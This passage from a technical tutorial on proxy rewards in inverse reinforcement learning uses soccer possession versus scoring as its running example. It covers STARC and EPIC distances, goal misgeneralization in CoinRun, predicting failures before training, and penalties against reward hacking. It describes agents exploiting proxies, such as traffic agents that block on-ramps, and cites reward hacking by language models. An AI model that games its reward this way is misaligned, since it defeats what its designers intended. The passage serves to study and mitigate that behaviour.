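| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

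Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to contain an error that the distance measure could miss. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot far from the expert's route, where it is higher than at the goal. Expert play almost never reaches that spot, so on expert play the measured distance between Mirage and the true reward is as small as the distance between the true reward and itself. Using a mix of expert and random play exposed the error. An analyst who samples only professional matches could miss an error in the same way.

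STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a later family of distances. It removes shaping and also replaces each reward that depends on the next state with its average under the current rules. One version adjusts the reward by

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right],$$

where π is any fixed policy, V is its value function under R, and S′ is the random next state. The adjusted reward is then divided by its size, and the distance d is measured between the results.

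Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove a bound on regret. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the inferred one, and R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the true reward lost by switching from π₁ to π₂, and U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound shows that for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, and it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for one STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

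A STARC distance applies to only one set of rules. The earlier collision reward of 6 and −4 averages 0 at the observed exchange rate, so it does not affect the distance there, but it does at an exchange rate of 0. The analyst therefore needs to recalculate the distance for every set of rules that the trained player may face.

Estimates from samples can also be poor. In Reacher, the robot-arm task, the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was estimated at 0.90, but the true distance is 0. The method still ranked the copy as closer than the other rewards tested. Skalse and colleagues leave games with several agents to future work, so in soccer the analyst would have to hold the opponent's policy fixed.

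*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, in tasks where training a policy takes too many resources. The coefficient measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. Good agreement over the whole set can hide an error among the highest-ranked trajectories, which are the ones a policy is trained to produce.

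### Situations in which the objectives disagree

Much ordinary play is consistent with wanting goals, wanting the ball or wanting a good position, so an analyst can learn more by finding or arranging situations where these objectives lead to different actions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly when a situation distinguishes a proxy from the true goal. A situation does not distinguish them if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It may distinguish them by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible result on the true goal.

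The next table shows what a player would do under three simple rewards. The scoring reward gives 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. The possession reward gives 1 for every step that the player's team has the ball. The position reward gives 1 for every step that the player stands in front of the opponents' goal.

| Situation | Scoring | Possession | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player has the ball at an open goal | Shoot | Keep the ball | Stay there without shooting |
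| The team leads by a goal in the last minute, and the player has the ball in midfield with only a poor shot available | Keep the ball | Keep the ball | Run to the opponents' goal |
| The player can make a risky pass that creates a good chance or a safe pass backwards | Make the risky pass | Pass backwards | Make either pass, then run to the opponents' goal |
| The player is nearest to a loose ball far from goal | Fetch the ball | Fetch the ball | Run to the opponents' goal |
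| The player is unmarked in front of goal, and a teammate under pressure has the ball on the wing | Wait for a cross | Move closer to offer a safe pass | Stay there |

The open-goal test distinguishes a player that values scoring from one that values either proxy. If the player does not shoot, its response to the loose ball then shows whether it prefers possession or position.

Keeping the ball during a late lead could reflect a reward for either scoring or possession. Suppose a shot goes in one time in 20 and a miss lets the opponents score one time in five. Shooting is then worth 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.14 goals, so a player who maximises goals scored minus goals conceded should keep the ball, whatever the score. A player who mainly wants to win would take the same shot if the team were a goal behind, so the analyst can test for that motive by changing the score.

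Inferred rewards are often mixtures, and a mixture with a small possession reward can pass the open-goal test. The analyst can detect the possession reward by making the shot harder. In the earlier hold-or-score match, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an opponent who never wins the ball, a player with a possession reward of p shoots only if the chance of scoring is above 9p. At p = 0.05, the player takes a shot with a chance of 0.5 but refuses one with a chance of 0.4. A player who wants only goals takes both, because in that match waiting does not improve the shot.

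The analyst can try these situations on the observed players or on a policy trained on the inferred reward. The players' choices help show what they want, and the policy's choices show what it has learned from the reward. Because arranging situations for skilled players is expensive, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing among them. It first observes an expert under each available set of rules, then repeatedly picks the rules expected to provide the most new information about the reward. The algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The main results assume that the analyst knows which features matter and how noisy the expert's choices are.

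### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agents could still play, since they continued to avoid obstacles.

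The reward for the coin was correct throughout, but the policy learned a proxy. A player that fails in a situation that separates the proxy from the true objective may therefore have been trained on a good reward, so the analyst should check how much reward the failed behaviour earned.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere. How much variation is enough depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it within larger and larger regions around the top right corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

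Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why very rare exceptions may not be enough to stop a policy from learning a proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the coin is away from the end of the level in one training level in 1,000, and training stops when the average return is within 0.001 of the best possible. A policy that always runs to the end can meet that standard.

A success rate can also hide a proxy objective. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way reached the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, because an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. A soccer test needs a similar baseline, such as the number of goals scored by a player that shoots at random.

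Another of Langosco and colleagues' games more closely resembles ball possession. Agents received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys had no use.

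An agent's internal estimates would not have reliably predicted its behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent's value estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agents that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases.

### A forecast before training

Before training a new policy, an analyst can estimate whether training will make a suspected failure more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for robots whose reward models score camera images. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one.

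Training on a learned reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on actual task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The success rate alone would not have revealed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. The reward model also looked accurate, because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

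The check has four steps:

1. Run the initial policy many times.
2. Label each run as a success, the suspected failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward.
4. Compare the average score of the suspected failure with that of the runs it could replace. If it is higher, expect the failure to become more common.

The prediction comes from a formula for the best policy when training also penalises departures from the initial one:

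$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here τ is a run, π₀ is the initial policy, and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to π₀. The next table applies the formula to an invented soccer player, with β set to 1.

| How the attack ends | Inferred reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1.6 | 5% | 12% |
| Long possession without a goal | 1.5 | 15% | 34% |
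| Quick loss of the ball | 0.3 | 80% | 54% |

The average reward before training is 0.545. Goals and long possession both earn more than this, so training makes both more common, even though a goal earns the highest reward. Someone who counted only goals would see the player improve.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine of Luo, Xu and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Each check used between 120 and 512 runs, while one training run used 5,040. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the runs from video. But the check cannot predict a failure that nobody thought to label, and training may produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

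### Retraining under new conditions

The most direct test is to train a new player on the inferred reward, change the rules or the opponent, and count the goals. In the soccer grid experiments, matches at new exchange rates exposed the player that never scored. A thorough version has the following steps:

1. Fix the inferred reward and train several policies on it from scratch, with different random starting points.
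2. Train other policies on the true reward, using the same method and amount of training.
3. Test all of them with different exchange rates, opponents and pitch sizes.
4. Record goals scored and conceded, rounds without a winner and time spent on the ball.

Training a new policy from scratch matters because a reward may work only for the policy that developed alongside it. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, adversarial IRL trained two policies, each together with its own reward, and these policies had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained on the finished rewards had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

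Comparing a player trained on the inferred reward with policies trained on the true reward helps to distinguish a bad inferred reward from failed training. If the player scores fewer goals than those policies but collects more of the inferred reward, the inferred reward is at fault. If it scores fewer goals and also collects less of the inferred reward, the training may have failed.

Testing an inferred reward requires new conditions because the reward can rank the best outcome correctly and the others wrongly. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the mistake appears only when A is out of reach.

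Averages over several conditions can hide a failure in one of them. Villin and colleagues therefore judge an inferred reward r by its largest regret under any set of rules P:

$$\max_P\left[V_P^{*}(r^E)-V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r^E)\right]$$

The first term is the best possible value under the expert's true reward, rᴱ, and the second is the true value of the best policy for r. By this standard, a player that matches its opponent at two exchange rates but never scores at a third has failed badly.

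The length of training can also change the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains new policies for longer on rewards it has corrected. Most of these rewards remained effective, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy became worse when training ran for many more steps than were used while correcting the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends scoring policies by an independent criterion throughout training, which would also show when true performance starts to fall.

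### When no true score exists

Outside games, there is often no equivalent of a goal count, so people can instead watch the trained policy and judge what it does. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, in one set of humanoid tests, human raters judged all nine walking and crawling policies unnatural, although each had earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Raters need to see how an episode ends, because a short clip of skilful possession may look good even if the player never shoots.

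Separating situations are useful here as well, because the analyst needs to know only which action is right, not how much it is worth. The analyst can also use the inferred reward to predict what the observed players will do under new rules, then watch them play. For example, a coach could run two training games, one in which the scoring team keeps the ball after a goal and one in which it gives the ball up. Players who want to score will shoot at an open goal in both games, while players who want possession have a reason to hold back only in the second.

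If the analyst cannot arrange new games, Gleave and colleagues suggest inferring several rewards by different methods or from different data, and grouping them by the distance between them. They consider a large group more likely to be correct because several methods have reached a similar answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a prior or use the same matches, since they may then infer the same proxy.

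How closely an inferred reward must match the players' real objective depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who only wants to imitate someone can use a reward that misstates that person's intentions, as long as it improves the imitation. The same error would mislead an analyst who wants to learn what the person is trying to achieve.

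## Correcting or limiting a proxy reward

An analyst who finds a proxy in an inferred reward can try to remove it or limit the harm it does in training. The best remedy depends on what the analyst can still change. If the data are fixed but the analyst can repeat the inference, the easiest corrections are to link rewards that should be equal, as in the soccer grid experiments, or to pull the reward towards one for goals alone, as in the hockey study. Both use knowledge the analyst already has. An analyst without such knowledge needs new observations or a way to use the reward without trusting it completely.

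### Observing the players under other rules

Footage of a different game can remove ambiguity in an inferred reward that more footage of the same game does not. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside rescaling the reward and adding constants to it, which no experiment can detect and which do no harm. Other ambiguities remain only because the observed environment never forces the agent to choose between the goals it might have.

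Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a square y on the way has a smaller one. Moving the walls can show which is true. If x is 11 steps away, y is 4 steps away and the agent goes to y, then y must have a reward too. With a discount factor of 0.8, that reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

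Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could set every transition would need very few experiments to determine an agent's rewards. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state and gambling between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 800 states, the size of the soccer grid game, about 27 experiments would determine every state's reward to within a hundredth of the full range.

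Nobody can rearrange a soccer match so freely. Amin and Singh also study a more limited experimenter, who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Their method instead chooses several mazes one at a time, picking whichever is sure to rule out the most reward functions that are still possible.

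Cao and colleagues give an exact condition under which two environments are enough, for the noisy player whose choices reveal how much reward each mistake loses. Let p and γ be the transition probabilities and discount factor of one environment, and p̃ and γ̃ those of the other. The analyst looks for functions w and w̃ of the state that satisfy, for every state s and action a,

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s').$$

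Each side of the equation is a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. An error in the reward can go undetected only if it is a shaping term in both environments. If w or w̃ is constant in every solution, the two sets of observations determine the reward up to a constant.

Two training drills show how this separates possession from scoring. In both, player A has the ball in front of an open goal, nobody can take it away, and on each step A either shoots or waits. A goal is worth 1, and each step with the ball is worth an unknown amount c. The discount factor is 0.9, and A plays noisily with λ = 1. The drills differ only in what happens after a goal: in the first A gets the ball back, and in the second the drill ends.

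| Reward for each step with the ball (c) | Chance of shooting if A gets the ball back | Chance of shooting if a goal ends the drill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2% |

When A gets the ball back, shooting is better than waiting by exactly the value of a goal, so that drill measures the goal and gives no information about c. When a goal ends the drill, A gives up all later possession by scoring, and the shooting rate falls as c rises. (Even a player with c at 0 often delays, because ending the drill also ends its bonus for varying its actions.)

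Neither drill alone is enough to determine both values. A shooting rate of 17% in the drill that ends with a goal would also fit a player who places no value on possession and a value of only 0.1 on a goal. But that player would shoot 52% of the time in the other drill, not 73%. Together the two drills satisfy the condition, so they determine both values.

The rules of the two games must differ enough to change players' behaviour noticeably. If a goal ended the drill only one time in 100, players with c at 0 would shoot 71% of the time and players with c at 0.5 would shoot 70% of the time, and an analyst would need thousands of observations to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are nearly indistinguishable, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The method also assumes that the player wants the same things in both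 games, which may be false if one is a training drill and the other a cup final. If no single reward fits both sets of observations, the analyst knows that some assumption is wrong.

A game with no way to score can also be informative. When Villin and colleagues let their algorithm choose among 100 random mazes, it often chose ones in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Similarly, if the goals are removed from a soccer game, players who want only to score should stop caring who has the ball, while players who value possession will still compete for it.

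The choice of games limits what an observer can learn about the reward, however much play is observed. Villin and colleagues prove that when a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals, more demonstrations do not reduce the resulting error. They also inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The largest loss was 0.13 with their method for selecting a varied set of environments and 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. The environments were small enough for the researchers to calculate every policy exactly. Variety is not always necessary, however. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids, where feedback from one produces a reward that works in both, but feedback from the other does not.

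An analyst with only archived matches cannot change the rules, but may be able to combine data from many players. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data from agents that have different rewards in the same environment, assuming that a few shared components make up all the rewards. One agent's data can then fill gaps in another's, so an agent doesn't have to visit every state. Pooling helps only with situations that at least one player reaches.

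### Treating the reward as evidence

Even when no new observations are possible, the analyst can stop treating the reward as a definition of what to do. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind. In other settings, the reward's values may be accidental.

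Their method works with rewards that are weighted sums of features. If w̃ is the list of weights that the designer wrote down, the probability that w is the true list is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\,\beta\,w^{\mathsf T}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

φ̃ is the average feature count of an agent that follows the written reward in the original setting, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. P(w) is the prior. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that a list of weights isn't rated more likely just because it gives every behaviour a high score. If two lists of weights would have produced the same behaviour in the original setting, the method treats them as equally likely, apart from the prior, even though the designer wrote only one of them.

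To plan cautiously, the robot then samples many possible rewards from this distribution and picks the route with the best worst-case result across them. Planning for the average reward would not be cautious, because it means trusting a single reward, the mean.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward favoured reaching a target quickly and travelling on dirt. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava. The cautious robot avoided it because the original map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there.

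Another experiment tested a proxy reward. The robot had two sensors that agreed about the terrain on the designer's map, but on the test maps some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally went to those squares if the reward happened to rely on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. Caution still helped, but it helped less when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as a target.

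An analyst can apply the same idea to an inferred reward by treating the observed matches as the original setting. In the earlier example of a player one step from goal, possession rewards of 0 and 0.05 fitted the observed play equally well. The next table shows the value of each plan for a new player trained with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Plan | Possession worth 0 | Possession worth 0.05 | Average | Worst case |
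|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at once | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Keep the ball for ever | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A player who plans for the average keeps the ball, and a player who plans for the worst case scores.

This success depends on the choice of reference point, which a cautious planner needs because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the analyst measures every plan relative to keeping the ball. Scoring is then worth 0.99 if possession has no value and −3.96 if possession is worth 0.05. Because the worst case for scoring is below 0, the cautious player keeps the ball. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several reference points. The average behaviour in the original setting worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the original. In soccer, that would mean measuring plans relative to what the observed players did, which was to score.

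Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would drive around a pot of gold as well as lava. A cautious soccer player might likewise never try a good move that the observed players did not use. The method also fails if no combination of the chosen features comes close to the true reward. It assumes that designers make random errors, while an inferred reward often contains systematic ones, such as a possession value that comes from the analyst's prior.

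### Keeping the policy close to observed play

Sometimes the analyst can't change the reward, only the training. Stopping early limits how long a policy optimises the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as optimisation gets stronger, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it has risen and begun to fall, it won't recover. An analyst who can measure true results now and then can therefore strengthen optimisation gradually and stop at the first real decline.

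Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a different limit in *Correlated Proxies*, based on where the policy goes. Their test for a proxy, mentioned earlier, is a positive correlation r between the proxy R̃ and the true reward R over the states and actions that a base policy visits:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde J_0}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-J_0}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

J̃₀ and J₀ are the average proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. The average gives less weight to later visits, as discounting does. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

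Optimisation leads policies into situations where the proxy no longer tracks the true objective. In one test, a few automated cars tried to improve traffic on a motorway. The proxy was average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. A policy trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation's breakdown could not have been predicted from normal driving.

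Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward cannot fall below a certain level if the new policy visits only situations that the base policy also visits. Let G̃ be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each measured in its own standard deviations. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 1 instead, the bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ².

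Developers of language models use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the two policies' actions in each state, not how often they reach each state. A small change in actions can have a large effect over time. Suppose a real player in front of goal shoots on 10% of steps and a trained policy on 1%. Both keep the ball on at least 90% of steps, so their actions look similar, but the average wait before a shot rises from 10 steps to 100. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time to save money drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

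The usual penalty also measures difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which increases slowly when a policy does something that real players do very rarely. For example, if real players spend 1% of their time with the ball in front of goal and the trained policy spends 50% there, χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence is about 1.6, counting only whether a player is in that situation. If real players spent only 0.1% of their time there, χ² would be about 249, but the KL divergence would be only about 2.8.

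The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs in each of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the tomato task, a robot is supposed to water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing where all the plants look watered.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
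|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did worse than the base policy in every task. The penalty on visits prevented this and produced real gains, while the penalty on actions produced almost none in the pandemic and glucose tasks. A fifth test used a chatbot that gives a single answer, so penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent. In that test, χ² did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, from a base of 16.37).

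In the pandemic results, the penalised policy stayed near the base policy and gained only about a tenth as much as a policy trained on the true reward. A soccer policy that has to stay near recorded play will likewise improve on it only modestly, which may be a serious drawback if the recorded players are poor.

The published figures also use the best penalty strength for each task, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that analysts cannot do this in practice. They also found that policies trained with the original method still visited situations that the base policy never did. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network had received too little training. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits.

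Liu and colleagues then trained the policy for the worst reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Across five tasks, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method and earned similar true reward. If the analyst can list the features that matter, the worst reward is a weighted sum of them, and the weights show which features the policy could be exploiting. This version did less well when the list left out a feature of the true reward. Liu and colleagues still had to assume a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose it. The best values ranged from 0.3 for the traffic task to 0.9 for the glucose task.

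### Errors too large for a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which a KL penalty gives no protection. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error. The penalty fails when the error is *heavy-tailed* under the base policy, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. The result also holds when the penalty applies to the states visited.

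Suppose that, under the base policy, one attack in a million has a proxy reward error above 1,000. A policy that raises this frequency to one in 1,000 gains at least about 1 in average proxy reward, without scoring any more goals, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.006. If errors above a million occur once in 10¹² attacks, raising their frequency to one in a million also gains about 1, with a divergence of about 0.00001. A policy can therefore gain any amount of proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero. With a light tail, where an error of 1,000 might have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1.

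A χ² penalty is stricter here. Both of the lightly penalised changes above have a χ² of about 1, however extreme the error. But a χ² penalty also fails if the tail is heavy enough to make the proxy's standard deviation infinite, and the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* does not apply to such a proxy.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models for language and found mostly light tails. Yet Gao and colleagues found that language models get worse when they over-optimise such rewards. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors are not independent of the true value.

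Ball possession is probably a similar case. Discounting limits the total reward for possession, so the error cannot have a heavy tail. But the error depends strongly on scoring, because a player collects the most possession reward by never shooting.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails and can also help with possession. If an attack can earn at most 0.05 for possession, keeping the ball forever is worth much less than a goal. But capping the true objective does harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, if the reward for a soccer match could not exceed 1, a team leading by one goal would gain nothing by scoring again.

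### Turning possession into a potential

An analyst who can edit the reward can replace the reward for each step of possession with a potential-based shaping term that reflects the value of having the ball. The best policy is then the same as if only goals were rewarded. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that this also holds for players that choose actions partly at random and receive a bonus for varying them. They suggest using the value function of a task the agent has already solved as the potential. For example, an engineer could train a player on a small pitch and use the resulting values to speed up learning on a larger one.

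A match with a fixed end needs one more correction, because the shaping term for the final state doesn't disappear if play stops after a few steps. If the potential is 0.8 with the ball and −0.8 without it, finishing a ten-step drill with the ball is worth 0.56 more than finishing without it, which is more than half a goal. Setting the potential to 0 in the final state removes this bonus.

The conversion is a mistake if the players want the ball for its own sake. A coach may want to keep possession to rest tired players before another match, a benefit that goals in this match do not measure. In the earlier test with harder shots, a player who valued each step of possession at 0.05 refused a shot with a 0.4 chance of going in. A policy trained on the converted reward would take that shot, so it would model this player incorrectly.

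An analyst should therefore use the two drills to find out what the players want before converting anything. If the players shoot as often as people who want only goals, the conversion loses nothing.

For language models, *IR³* proposes several ways to edit a reward after splitting it into a clean part and a part that encourages reward hacking. The developer can train on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or set a ceiling on the hacking part and increase the penalty only when the model exceeds it. In soccer, subtracting possession would be risky because it would punish a team for keeping the ball even when that leads to a goal, while a ceiling would not penalize ordinary possession.

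### Choosing a remedy

Arranging new games is the best first step when the analyst can do it, because the results also show whether possession is a proxy. With the other remedies, the analyst must either guess whether it is one or accept a worse policy because they don't know.

| What the analyst can change | Remedy | Main cost or failure |
|---|---|---|
| The games that the players play | Observe them where possession and scoring conflict | Games that differ too little leave the reward uncertain |
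| The inference | Link equal rewards, or pull the reward towards goals | Wrong assumptions become part of the reward |
| How the policy uses the reward | Plan for the worst reward that fits the evidence | The policy avoids good new moves, and a bad reference point can reverse its choice |
| The terms of the reward | Turn possession into a potential | The policy ignores any real wish for possession |
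| Only the training | Penalise unusual states and actions, or stop early | The policy improves little on recorded play, and the analyst must guess how good the proxy is |
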